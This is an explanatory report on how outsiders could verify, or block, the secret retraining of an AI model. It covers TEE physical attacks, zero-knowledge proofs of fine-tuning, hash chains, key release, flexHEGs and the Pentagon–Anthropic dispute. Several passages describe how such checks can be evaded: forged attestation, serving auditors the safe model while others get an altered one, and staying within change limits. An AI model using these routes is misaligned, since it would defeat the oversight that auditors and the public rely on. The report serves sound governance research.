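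Before a training run, a verifier should know which chips will take part and where they are. Otherwise, the verifier can't distinguish a well-guarded machine's report from one sent by a machine that an attacker has already opened up.

### What physical access does to the guarantee

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken these protections. In 2025, academics published two attacks on servers with an older type of memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October and worked on the current type. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers, from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, could extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. According to Schneier, the attack also defeated NVIDIA's latest protections.

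An attack published in September 2026 could both read and change protected data, while earlier attacks on current servers could only read it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine and a device that costs less than $200 to build. On an Intel system, the researchers overwrote the measurement taken when a protected virtual machine starts. A machine under the attacker's control could then pass as the trusted one, which defeats the comparison that remote attestation relies on.

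In November 2026, researchers described two more attacks on AMD's version. One could let a rogue cloud host alter protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

The chip makers mostly reply that they never promised to stop people with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats such attacks as "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does too, and says the company plans no mitigation. AMD gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an attack that required access to the motherboard.

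AMD sometimes makes an exception. In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the company's threat model. AMD treats attacks through software as its responsibility. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned fixes for a flaw that an administrator could exploit without opening the machine.

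Schneier rejects the makers' defence, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, in a more forgiving comment on the post, thinks the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He thinks real physical protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, the specialised devices that banks and others use to guard keys.

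For ordinary cloud customers, Stubbs's position seems reasonable. The cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose business if it attacked its own customers' servers. Binding a training run is much harder, because the owner of the chips is the party that made the promise. It has the building, the staff and as much time as it likes, so if it wants to cheat, it can carry out the attacks that the makers say their chips don't protect against.

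To fake an attested run on 2,048 machines, an owner would probably have to compromise many of them, since a verifier can require a separate certified chip for each. A short retraining job might need only a few machines, or even one, so physical attacks are a bigger threat to evidence about retraining than to evidence about pretraining.

A maker can cancel the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only after someone discovers the leak. The online commenter tjade273 concedes that some of these attacks are hard to carry out on many chips, but argues that a single effective one can make a whole generation of GPUs impossible to control. That may be too pessimistic about flaws that a maker can patch, but it seems about right for flaws in the design of a server's memory, which software updates can't fix and the makers don't intend to fix.

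How easily someone can exploit this depends on who they are. An executive who wants to retrain a model without colleagues knowing would need help from people in the data centre, and more help if another company runs the data centre. A government may be able to order the developer, the cloud company and the chip maker to cooperate.

### Purpose-built chips and additional layers

These weaknesses are the main argument for chips designed specifically for verification. Such a chip could have the anti-tamper protection that Stubbs describes, and its makers could publish the design for rival parties to inspect. It would also do a simpler job than a general-purpose processor, which should leave fewer places for mistakes.

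Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that a handful of companies own the relevant chip designs, and states that distrust each other can't base an agreement on one firm's supply chain. The second is that the system would take six to ten years to build, by their estimate. Engineers would have to specify the chip, design it, prove the design correct and manufacture it. The chip would then have to be certified and installed across whole clusters. Counting from 2026, regulators would get a working system between 2032 and 2036. An open design would solve the first problem but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on the hardware.

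Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rival method, so they have some reason to stress the delay. Their method may also need attested hardware, because its network tap misses traffic inside each machine. They consider using trusted execution on the GPUs to cover that traffic.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats today's trusted execution environments as a stopgap. Developers could write and test their checks on existing chips, then move them to more trustworthy hardware once it exists. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but until then the checks run on chips that their owner can attack.

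*OVIG* calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary", and Baker and colleagues plan for that incompleteness by proposing six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Someone who forged a chip's report would also have to deceive the monitoring devices and keep the staff quiet.

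## Proving the safety-training stage, and that nothing came after it

A demand to retrain a finished model would most likely target the later training stages, which shape what the model refuses and take much less computation than pretraining.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model to refuse dangerous requests and announces the result as its safe model. Months later, under pressure, the developer trains the model a little further so that it stops refusing some of those requests, then serves the altered version to the public and still calls it the safe model. Outsiders would want to know whether the safety training took place, and whether the public is still getting the model it produced.

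### Proving fine-tuning one example at a time

Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest of the later stages to prove, because the developer has all the examples before it starts. Two published systems simplify the task further by covering only LoRA. This method keeps an original matrix of weights W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and B has 8 columns (a rank of 8), the developer trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

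In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented what they call the first zero-knowledge proof system for fine-tuning large language models this way. It proves all three parts of a training step: running the example through the model, backpropagating the error, and updating B and A. For operations that don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

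| | Model with 3 billion weights | Model with 13 billion weights (OPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 122 s | 249 s |
| Time to commit to the weights | 156 s | 554 s |
| Time to check the proof | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

The tests used one GPU, and each step covered a single training example. The paper describes the proofs as roughly three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but its figures for the smaller model suggest less of a gap. An ordinary step took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took about 140 times as long, or about 310 times as long with the commitments.

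If each example takes 249 seconds to prove, proving 10,000 would take one GPU about 29 days, plus the time for commitments. A developer could presumably divide the work among many GPUs. This is expensive, but a company that trains large models could afford it for a small safety stage.

Some earlier systems saved work by proving only randomly chosen steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two of them, zkMLaaS and VeriML. As with replay checks, sampling protects a short safety stage less well than it protects a long run.

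### Tying the proof to data and a policy

A proof that each update was correct is more useful if it also shows which data the developer used. Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues' system for limiting how much data a run takes from each source, links the proof to the data. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of the policy manifest. The developer then proves every step and combines the proofs into one, which shows that the declared procedure leads from the starting weights to the final ones.

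With a LoRA rank of 8 and examples of up to 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds on a server with up to four GPUs. Doubling the rank raised this to 31.2 seconds. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate partway through, the proof failed immediately.

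The fine-tuned models were 2% to 3% worse at predicting text, on a standard measure, than models trained without proofs, because the proofs use approximations of some operations.

These proving times are surprisingly short. Each step covered 64 examples, so the system used at least 100 times less GPU time per example than VeriLoRA did for its smallest model. The paper doesn't give the base model's name or size, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a better method.

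The policy also doesn't ensure that a run includes any safety training, because its quotas are upper limits. In the experiments, the manifest allowed at most 1,800 safety examples in each pass through the data, so a run that used none would have satisfied it. To confirm that safety training took place, an auditor would have to ask for the number of safety examples used. The system lets the developer reveal the total for one category without revealing the examples.

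Neither system is ready for a safety stage that updates all of a model's weights. Akgül and colleagues think proving this kind of fine-tuning takes too much computation to do routinely.

### An earlier test for customers

*vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs much less computation, for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer adds a few training examples whose prompts end with an unusual phrase and whose answers start with an unusual "signature". After training, the customer tries about ten of these prompts. If the signature appears often enough, the provider almost certainly trained on the customer's data.

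The planted examples made up 0.5% of the dataset in the main experiments, and the chance of passing by luck was around 10⁻⁴⁰. The method worked on models with up to 13 billion weights and on GPT-4, whose weights the customer never sees.

The test checks only for the planted examples, so it can't rule out other training. In the example, the altered model might well still produce the signature it learned during the safety stage.

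### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In reinforcement learning, the developer can commit only to the prompts in advance, because the model writes the answers during training. Each new batch of answers comes from the updated weights, so a false update early in the run affects all the data that follow.

The answers are also random, because a language model writes one token at a time and draws each one from the probabilities it has calculated for the candidates (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). The training runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model's unadjusted probabilities.

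Committing to the random seeds, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, makes the draws repeatable only if the probabilities are repeatable too. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6000, and the software chooses "yes" if its random number is below that value and "no" otherwise. A random number of 0.59995 gives "yes". If a verifier's GPU rounds differently and calculates a probability of 0.5999, the same random number gives "no", and everything the model writes afterwards may change. Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, so both would have to give repeatable results.

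A developer may replace the reward model, which scores the model's outputs, during the run, and each version needs its own commitment. If the model practises using a search engine or a website, the results can change from one day to the next, so a verifier can't expect to reproduce them later and has to rely on a record of what the model originally saw.

### The parts that researchers have verified

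Little published work verifies reinforcement learning for language models, even in late 2026. Two systems cover different parts of it.

The first checks the model's answers. In Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights using answers generated on strangers' computers. Those contributors had an incentive to cheat, for instance by using a smaller model. The main defence is a method called TOPLOC:

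1. While generating an answer, the contributor's computer records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens.
2. A validator with the same weights runs the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which can be 100 times faster than generating it.
3. The validator compares the internal states, allowing for small differences between GPUs.

Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Other checks look for answers that end too early or contain too many tokens the model would rarely choose. A formula assigns the prompts, so contributors can't pick easy ones. But these checks don't control which random numbers are used to generate an answer, so a contributor might still be able to generate several answers and submit a favourite.

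Jaghouar and colleagues designed all this to protect the developer from its contributors. The computers that update the weights are in the trusted part of the system, and nothing proves to outsiders that the updates were correct.

The second system, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), proves that a score came from a committed reward model without revealing the model. In tests on reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

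VRMaaS's proof also ties each score to a particular request. Without this, a provider could attach an old score to a new answer. In a comparison, a general-purpose proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution like this, while VRMaaS rejected every substitution the researchers tried.

The proof covers a rounded version of the reward model, which ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original 93.5% to 99% of the time. A developer would need to use the rounded version during training as well, or some of the proven scores would differ from the ones used to train the model. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each, proving all 80,000 scores would take between 46 and 191 days at the measured speeds, unless the developer ran many proofs at once.

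Neither system proves the step in which the scores change the weights. Akgül and colleagues describe how they would adapt their proofs to preference training, in which the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, but report no measurements. Preference training would be easier to prove than reinforcement learning because the pairs can exist before the run.

There appears to be no published zero-knowledge proof yet of a complete reinforcement-learning stage for a language model. Attested hardware could record such a stage without anyone having to repeat it, but the record would be only as trustworthy as the hardware.

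### A valid proof of the wrong model

Even a perfect proof of the safety stage would remain valid if the model were secretly retrained afterward, because the proof covers the safe model and not the one people are using.

A chain of hashes helps by giving the declared training a definite end. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, each link depends on the one before:

hₜ₊₁ = H( hₜ ∥ H(Δₜ) ∥ ηₜ ∥ metaₜ )

Here hₜ is the hash at step t, Δₜ is the change to the weights, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ records details such as the batch. A developer that fine-tunes the model later can either add the fine-tuning to the chain, where everyone can see it, or leave it out, in which case the altered weights won't match the declared final ones, even if only one weight has changed. An auditor's signature on the last link, as in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, prevents the developer from quietly extending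 the chain afterwards.

To make this comparison, an outsider needs a plain hash of the final weights. Akgül and colleagues describe hₜ as a hash of the weights at step t, but the formula above gives a hash of the whole history up to that step. Someone with only the model file couldn't calculate the history hash, so the developer would have to publish both hashes.

Training also doesn't always follow a single sequence of steps. The K2 Team merged five sets of weights after reinforcement learning, so a complete record would need to cover all five branches and include a proof that the developer merged them as stated.

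A chain can show only that a given set of weights is the last one in the declared run. If the developer trains a copy of the safe model further on another machine, the chain will look the same.

### Limiting how far a model has moved

Developers need to update their models, so requiring an exact match may be too strict. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, allow some change and prove that it stays within a declared limit. If W₀ is the trusted model's weights and W* is the new model's, the change is

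Δ = W* − W₀

The limit can apply to the overall size of Δ, the number of weights that change, or the rank of the change in each matrix. The proof reveals neither set of weights and doesn't require a record of the training. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, producing the proof took about six minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds.

In tests, the checks on rank and on the number of changed weights caught all 1,000 violations. The paper also reports that the check on overall size caught 498 of 500 updates that were 50% too large. That result is doubtful, because with the paper's stated threshold and number of random tests, the check should catch only about one in eight of them.

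Whether a limit like this catches the secret retraining depends on how the developer does it. Suppose the safety stage was a rank-8 LoRA update, and the policy allows a change of at most rank 8 from the base model. If the developer then adds a separate rank-8 update, the combined change will usually have rank 16 and fail. If the developer instead continues training the two thin matrices from the safety stage, the change still has rank 8 and passes.

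Shang and colleagues say that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves. A small update that removes refusals can satisfy the same limit as one that fixes a bug.

### Checking the model behind the answers

Anyone who downloads a model can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. But most people use leading models through a website or an app and never see the weights, so they have to trust that the company is running the model it describes. Allen and colleagues note that organisations fairly often claim to run one program while people suspect them of running another.

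TOPLOC can check this link too. A validator with the safe model's weights could test whether those weights produced a given answer. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the method reliably detects compressed or malicious versions of a model. But the validator needs the weights, which a developer would probably give only to a few auditors.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting anyone check an answer against a public commitment to the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for producing such proofs, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. VRMaaS proves a pass through a smaller reward model in under four minutes. Both systems are too slow for a live conversation but could work for checking a sample of answers later.

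Attested hardware can tie each answer to a model's hash much faster, but only if the owner hasn't broken into the machine.

Whichever method a developer uses has to connect the answer to the end of the training record. The published systems commit to weights in different ways, so someone would also need to show that both commitments refer to the same model. Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour, because the developer could change the system prompt or the filters around the model without retraining.

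### The secret retraining, check by check

In the example, the developer has a valid record of the safety stage but serves the altered model. The published checks would give these results:

| Check | Does it reveal the altered model? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the safety stage | No; the proof is still valid | The published proof |
| Planted signature (vTune) | Probably not, unless later training erased it | Examples planted before the safety stage |
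| Hash of the weights | Yes | The weights that the server is using |
| Limit on the change from the safe model | Only if the retraining exceeded the limit | A proof about the served weights |
| TOPLOC | It should | The safe model's weights and fingerprints from the server |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Yes; the server can't produce a valid one | A server that provides proofs |

The last two checks cover only the answers that someone tests. A developer that can recognise an auditor's requests could send them to the safe model and everyone else's to the altered one. Checking a sample of ordinary users' answers, chosen after the server has replied, would make this much harder.

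All of these checks also assume that the altered model reaches people who want to know that it was altered. If a government demanded an altered model for its own use, the developer could deliver it privately and keep serving the safe model to the public. Every public check would pass, and only the government's users could notice the difference.

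## Designs that would block an unapproved run

Detection fails if nobody who would object sees the altered model. Blocking the retraining would avoid this problem. Retraining a model requires data, the current weights and chips, and some published designs try to stop a developer from using one of these without approval.

The recording systems in earlier sections don't block unapproved runs. AICert, the prototype from Aguirre and Millet, certifies what happened in a fine-tuning run and would issue an equally valid certificate for a run that nobody had approved.

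### Keys that open only for approved code

With conditional key release, a file is encrypted and a key service gives the key only to a program whose attestation matches an approved list. A company that owned both the encrypted file and the computers still could not open the file with any program not on the list.

Google uses this method to keep people's data from its own staff. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, published the original design. A later version now trains language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, as described by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. It works like this:

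1. Google writes a training program and puts its full text in an access policy, along with hashes of the software that will run it. It publishes the policy in a public log that allows additions but not deletions.
2. A phone checks that the log includes both the policy and the key service's own software, which runs in a trusted execution environment.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
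4. The training program starts in another trusted execution environment and asks for the decryption key. The key service releases the key only if the program and the software running it match the policy.
5. The program trains the model, adding random noise to protect individuals' privacy, and releases the weights.

If someone at Google changes a line of code, the program no longer matches the policy and can't get the key. Google also can't attach a new policy to data that phones have already uploaded.

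The key service records how programs have used the data, because repeated runs could reveal more than one run would. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), which covers a related Google system for usage statistics, reports that the service keeps this record and the keys in the same memory, so an operator who restarts the service to erase the record also destroys the keys.

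The design also lets training resume after a crash. The training program regularly saves its progress, encrypted so that only the same program can read it. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases weights every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It can restart from its saved progress after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier point, because that would let the operator see a second version of weights it had already received.

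The system works well for its purpose. It collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days for a Japanese model. An English model took three weeks to train, down from two months for the previous one. A test with 3.5 million phones in each group found no loss of typing speed.

However, these models have at most 10 million weights and train without GPUs. The largest K2-Horizon model is about 37,500 times bigger. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need GPUs and faster communication between the protected machines.

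A bigger limitation here is that the system protects the data but not the model. The finished weights come out unencrypted, so Google can train them further on any other data it has. Blocking that would require keeping the finished weights encrypted too, as the system already does with the checkpoints it saves during a run.

The operator can also give the program settings and other information while it runs, and these inputs don't appear in the public log. Daly and colleagues allow this because auditors can read the program and confirm that no such input could weaken the privacy guarantee. Confirming that no such input could change a model's behavior would be much harder, since a different learning rate or an extra file of examples might change it.

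The guarantee also depends on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the chips from their threat model, as the chip makers do. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the service provider don't collude. Keys are supposed to expire, but the key service has no reliable clock, so an operator could keep old data readable for longer by reporting the wrong time.

### Approval by several parties

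Google signs its own access policies. Outsiders can see in the log which programs Google has approved, but can't veto them. Eichner and colleagues note that phones could also require a signature from someone else, such as an independent auditor, but the production system they describe doesn't use this option.

Some researchers would go further and require several parties to take part in the training itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance, in which training or using a model requires all parties to agree. It lists several possible methods, including trusted hardware.

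Secure multi-party computation divides each number into shares. For example, to store a weight of 7, one company might hold 12 and another −5, which add up to 7. If they choose the shares at random, neither company can work out the weight alone, and they have to cooperate on every calculation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers without decrypting them, so whoever holds the key controls access to the result.

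Both methods require a great deal of extra computation and communication. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that neither could be used to train large neural networks. They tested an alternative with less overhead, in which each party holds only some of the model's weights.

The danger is that one party could recreate the missing weights through training. The team measured how much training this took for someone who had the rest of the weights and either all the training data or a simulator of the model's environment. Recovery was harder for models trained with reinforcement learning than for those trained on labelled examples. The difficulty also depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number.

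Martic and colleagues concluded that splitting a model might work in some settings where training is very expensive. It would probably offer less protection against a government or a large company, which could afford the extra training. Splitting also lets any party stop the model's ordinary use by refusing to cooperate.

Approval is useful only if the approvers understand what they are approving. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) discusses this problem for institutions that run each other's code on their own sensitive data. When every site reviews the code itself, the sites duplicate work and their standards vary. A single central reviewer creates a bottleneck, and every site has to trust it. Both problems would be worse for a developer that changes its training code every day.

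### Chips that check the rules first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control the chips instead of particular files. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through this second processor, which could block work that broke its rules.

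In one version, the developer submits a training job with a description of every calculation it will perform. The guarantee processor checks this description against the rules before the job starts. During the run, it recalculates random samples of the results to confirm that the chip is doing the work described. The developer gets the results and a signed record, which it can use to show others that the job followed the rules without revealing the details.

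Developers can't fully describe some jobs in advance, such as training a mixture-of-experts model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they could declare each operation in such a job as it happens. By its rough estimate, the combined log for 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte per second, so the processors would have to divide up the checking and summarise the results.

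Petrie and colleagues describe several kinds of rule that could affect retraining:

- The chips could refuse a training run unless a particular authority, or several authorities, had signed it.
- They could require a licence that expires. The owner could prevent a "stop" command from reaching a chip, but it can't keep a chip running by blocking messages if the chip needs a new licence to continue.
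- They could encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved chips could read them.
- The owner could make a binding commitment, which is a rule that it chooses for its own chips and can't remove for a fixed period. The chips could prove to others that the rule was in force.

The binding commitment comes closest to what a developer would need to bind itself, but the commitment would also have to keep the weights on approved chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fine-tune unencrypted weights elsewhere once they leave these chips. They expect flexHEGs to govern only the work that needs the most computing power, because some ordinary chips will always be available. Retraining a model to remove refusals may need few enough chips to fall outside these controls.

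The rules also have to be precise enough for a processor to check, which excludes any that depend on a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities. The chip can't detect whether the user plans to fix or exploit them.

Enforcement also needs stronger physical protection than verification. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it may be enough for verification that tampering leaves visible signs, but a chip that enforces rules has to disable itself before an attacker can bypass them. One proposed way to disable the chip is to blow many microscopic fuses inside it. A software flaw could do more damage than physical tampering if it let someone unlock many chips at once.

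Such a flaw is one reason to doubt that blocking is always better than detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rival states whose chips enforce the same rules. If one state secretly finds a way around them, the other is still bound and may take a long time to free its own chips. Under an agreement that relies only on detection, the second state could respond as soon as it discovered the violation. Agreements based on detection are therefore likely to be more stable in most cases, according to the paper.

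FlexHEGs are still a proposal. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a goal of having them ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. It outlined a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million and estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. New firmware for existing chips would be faster, but physical attacks can sometimes bypass the check that a chip runs only signed firmware.

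### The destroyed administrator cards

Somebody can still change the rules in Google's system and most versions of flexHEGs. Google can publish a new policy for future data, and whoever controls a flexHEG's rules can sign an update. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes a system in which Apple gave up the power to change the rules.

iCloud Keychain stores users' passwords. Apple keeps an encrypted recovery record for each user, guarded by a group of hardware security modules. To recover the passwords, a user has to prove knowledge of a security code. Each module separately checks that the user hasn't made too many attempts, and a majority must agree before the group releases the record. After ten failed attempts, the group destroys it.

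The modules' firmware contains these rules. Apple reports that it has destroyed the administrator cards needed to change that firmware, and that any attempt to alter it makes the modules delete their private key.

The attempt limit matters because a short code is easy to guess with unlimited tries. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so ten random guesses have a one in 100,000 chance of success. Someone who could install new firmware could remove the limit and try every code. With the cards destroyed, neither a dishonest employee nor Apple's management, even under orders, should be able to install such firmware on the existing modules.

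Outsiders still have to trust Apple's statement that no usable cards remain. Destroying the cards also doesn't stop Apple from setting up new modules with different rules for future records.

This approach suits a backup service because the program is small and its job rarely changes. It checks a code, counts attempts, and releases or destroys a record. Training code, however, changes constantly. If the K2 Team had permanently locked all its code and settings before its run, it couldn't have made any unplanned adjustments later.

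Losing the key would also be much worse for a developer than for Apple's users. If Apple's modules delete their keys, users can enrol again, and most presumably still have their passwords on a phone or computer. A developer that lost the only key to its weights would lose the model. It could keep a spare copy elsewhere, but then someone could retrain that copy.

### The amendment problem

Locking a model's weights creates a dilemma called the amendment problem. A permanent lock would block urgent repairs, such as removing a newly discovered backdoor. If the lock allows approved repairs, anyone who wants a harmful change can pressure the people who approve them.

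The most common response is to require several approvers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a rule under which a chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it. To force through a harmful change, someone has to persuade or coerce *k* approvers. To block a repair, it takes

n − k + 1

refusals. With five approvers, the choices look like this:

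| Signatures required | Approvers needed for a harmful change | Refusals that would block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so any increase in protection against harmful changes makes repairs easier to block by the same amount. The numbers are valid only if the approvers can act independently, and five executives at one company may all have to follow the same order.

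A system could require more signatures for larger changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a large majority for replacing the whole rule system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. This could speed up routine fixes, but it would be hard to apply to a model's weights, because even a small change to them can remove refusals.

An update could also change who approves future updates. A group that gained enough signatures once could then remove the other approvers.

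*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* starts with a stricter arrangement for treaties, in which a few major states or groups of states would all have to sign each new rule. This makes abuse difficult, but agreement may be slow, and the state most willing to accept risks could veto any new restriction. Requiring only a supermajority would remove the veto, but it could also let a group of states impose rules that harm a rival.

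The choice of approvers matters as much as their number. A developer worried about improper demands from its own government would gain little from a licence that only that government could issue. The paper warns that governments could abuse the additional power such licences would give them over individual chip users.

#### Expiry dates and delays

A new rule has no effect on chips whose owners refuse to install it. The flexHEG proposals deal with this by giving each version of the rules an expiry date, perhaps three months away. Chips that haven't received a new version by then stop working or switch to a more restrictive mode.

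Expiry dates could also let an approver pressure the others by refusing to sign any new version until they met its demands. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting a majority of approvers extend the current version. But some approvers might agree to a stricter version in public and then secretly extend the old one for their own data centres.

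The paper offers three partial remedies. Extensions could require more signatures, although this makes it easier to delay the whole system. Chips could report which version they are running, although a state might claim to have lost some of its chips. Devices could hold approvers' signing keys, number every signature and refuse to sign conflicting versions, but how this would work needs more research.

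The length of each licence involves a similar compromise. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an urgent correction for up to three months. Shorter licences would get corrections installed sooner but would interrupt operators more often. The paper suggests starting with licences of about a month, while people are still finding bugs, and lengthening them once the software is stable.

Under a binding commitment, even the developer can't remove the rule before it expires. This could protect a developer from a sudden demand, but it would also delay an urgent repair that the rule didn't allow. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants promise to renew their commitments well before they expire. If one didn't renew, everyone else would then know that a change might be coming.

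#### Public logs

A public log can make it much harder for approvers to keep a bad decision secret, though it can't stop them from making one. Google's phones won't upload data under a policy that isn't in a log run by an independent non-profit. Google therefore can't secretly use a different policy for a few phones unless the log's operator helps it or someone steals the operator's signing key.

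Auditors still have to read what the log contains. Cheu and colleagues explain that one policy can authorise several versions of a program, so that Google can update its software without changing the policy each time. This means auditors have to examine every authorised version, including those that may never run.

Anyone can show the signature on an update to prove that an approver signed it. Proving that the approver didn't sign an update is harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the approver's key.

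#### Limits on future changes

Designers could also make some rules permanent and leave the rest open to amendment. David Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEGs included permanent limits on what future rules could require, such as a ban on rules that force chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this probably isn't feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define the forbidden rules precisely and get the permanent firmware right the first time. There is also little reason to expect people with the power to set the rules to limit that power.

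A simpler option is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. This protects chip owners from oppressive new restrictions, but it would not stop someone from loosening the rules so that a developer could skip a required safety-training stage.

Designers could also include a permanent set of basic permissions, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares to a bill of rights. Even if the approvers never agreed on another update, owners could still run certain safe programs or do small amounts of any kind of computing. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in these permissions later, and the allowance for small jobs might be enough to fine-tune a model.

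Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to protect chip owners from abuse is probably to use flexHEGs only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and not to force updates on anyone. A developer could then choose its own restrictions and how long they last, but someone who wanted the developer to retrain a model could wait for the restrictions to expire and press the developer not to renew them.

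## Demands to retrain a model, in practice and in law

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up two limits on how the military could use Claude. Although the dispute was about a contract rather than training, it shows what a government can do to a developer that refuses a demand. Two courts judged the government's response very differently.

### Two limits in a contract

The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026. It relies mostly on undisputed facts.

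American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon (called the Department of War in the court papers) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. Training shapes which requests the model will carry out. Monitoring software checks for harmful use and sometimes intervenes. Customers accept a usage policy as part of their contract. Claude Gov has some of the trained restrictions, but its monitoring software can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the risk scores that the software records.

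In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction from its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible.

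The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

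Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. By then the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

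The formal designations followed on March 3, under two different laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it received one of the key documents only on March 19, ten days after it sued. On March 4, the day after the designations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

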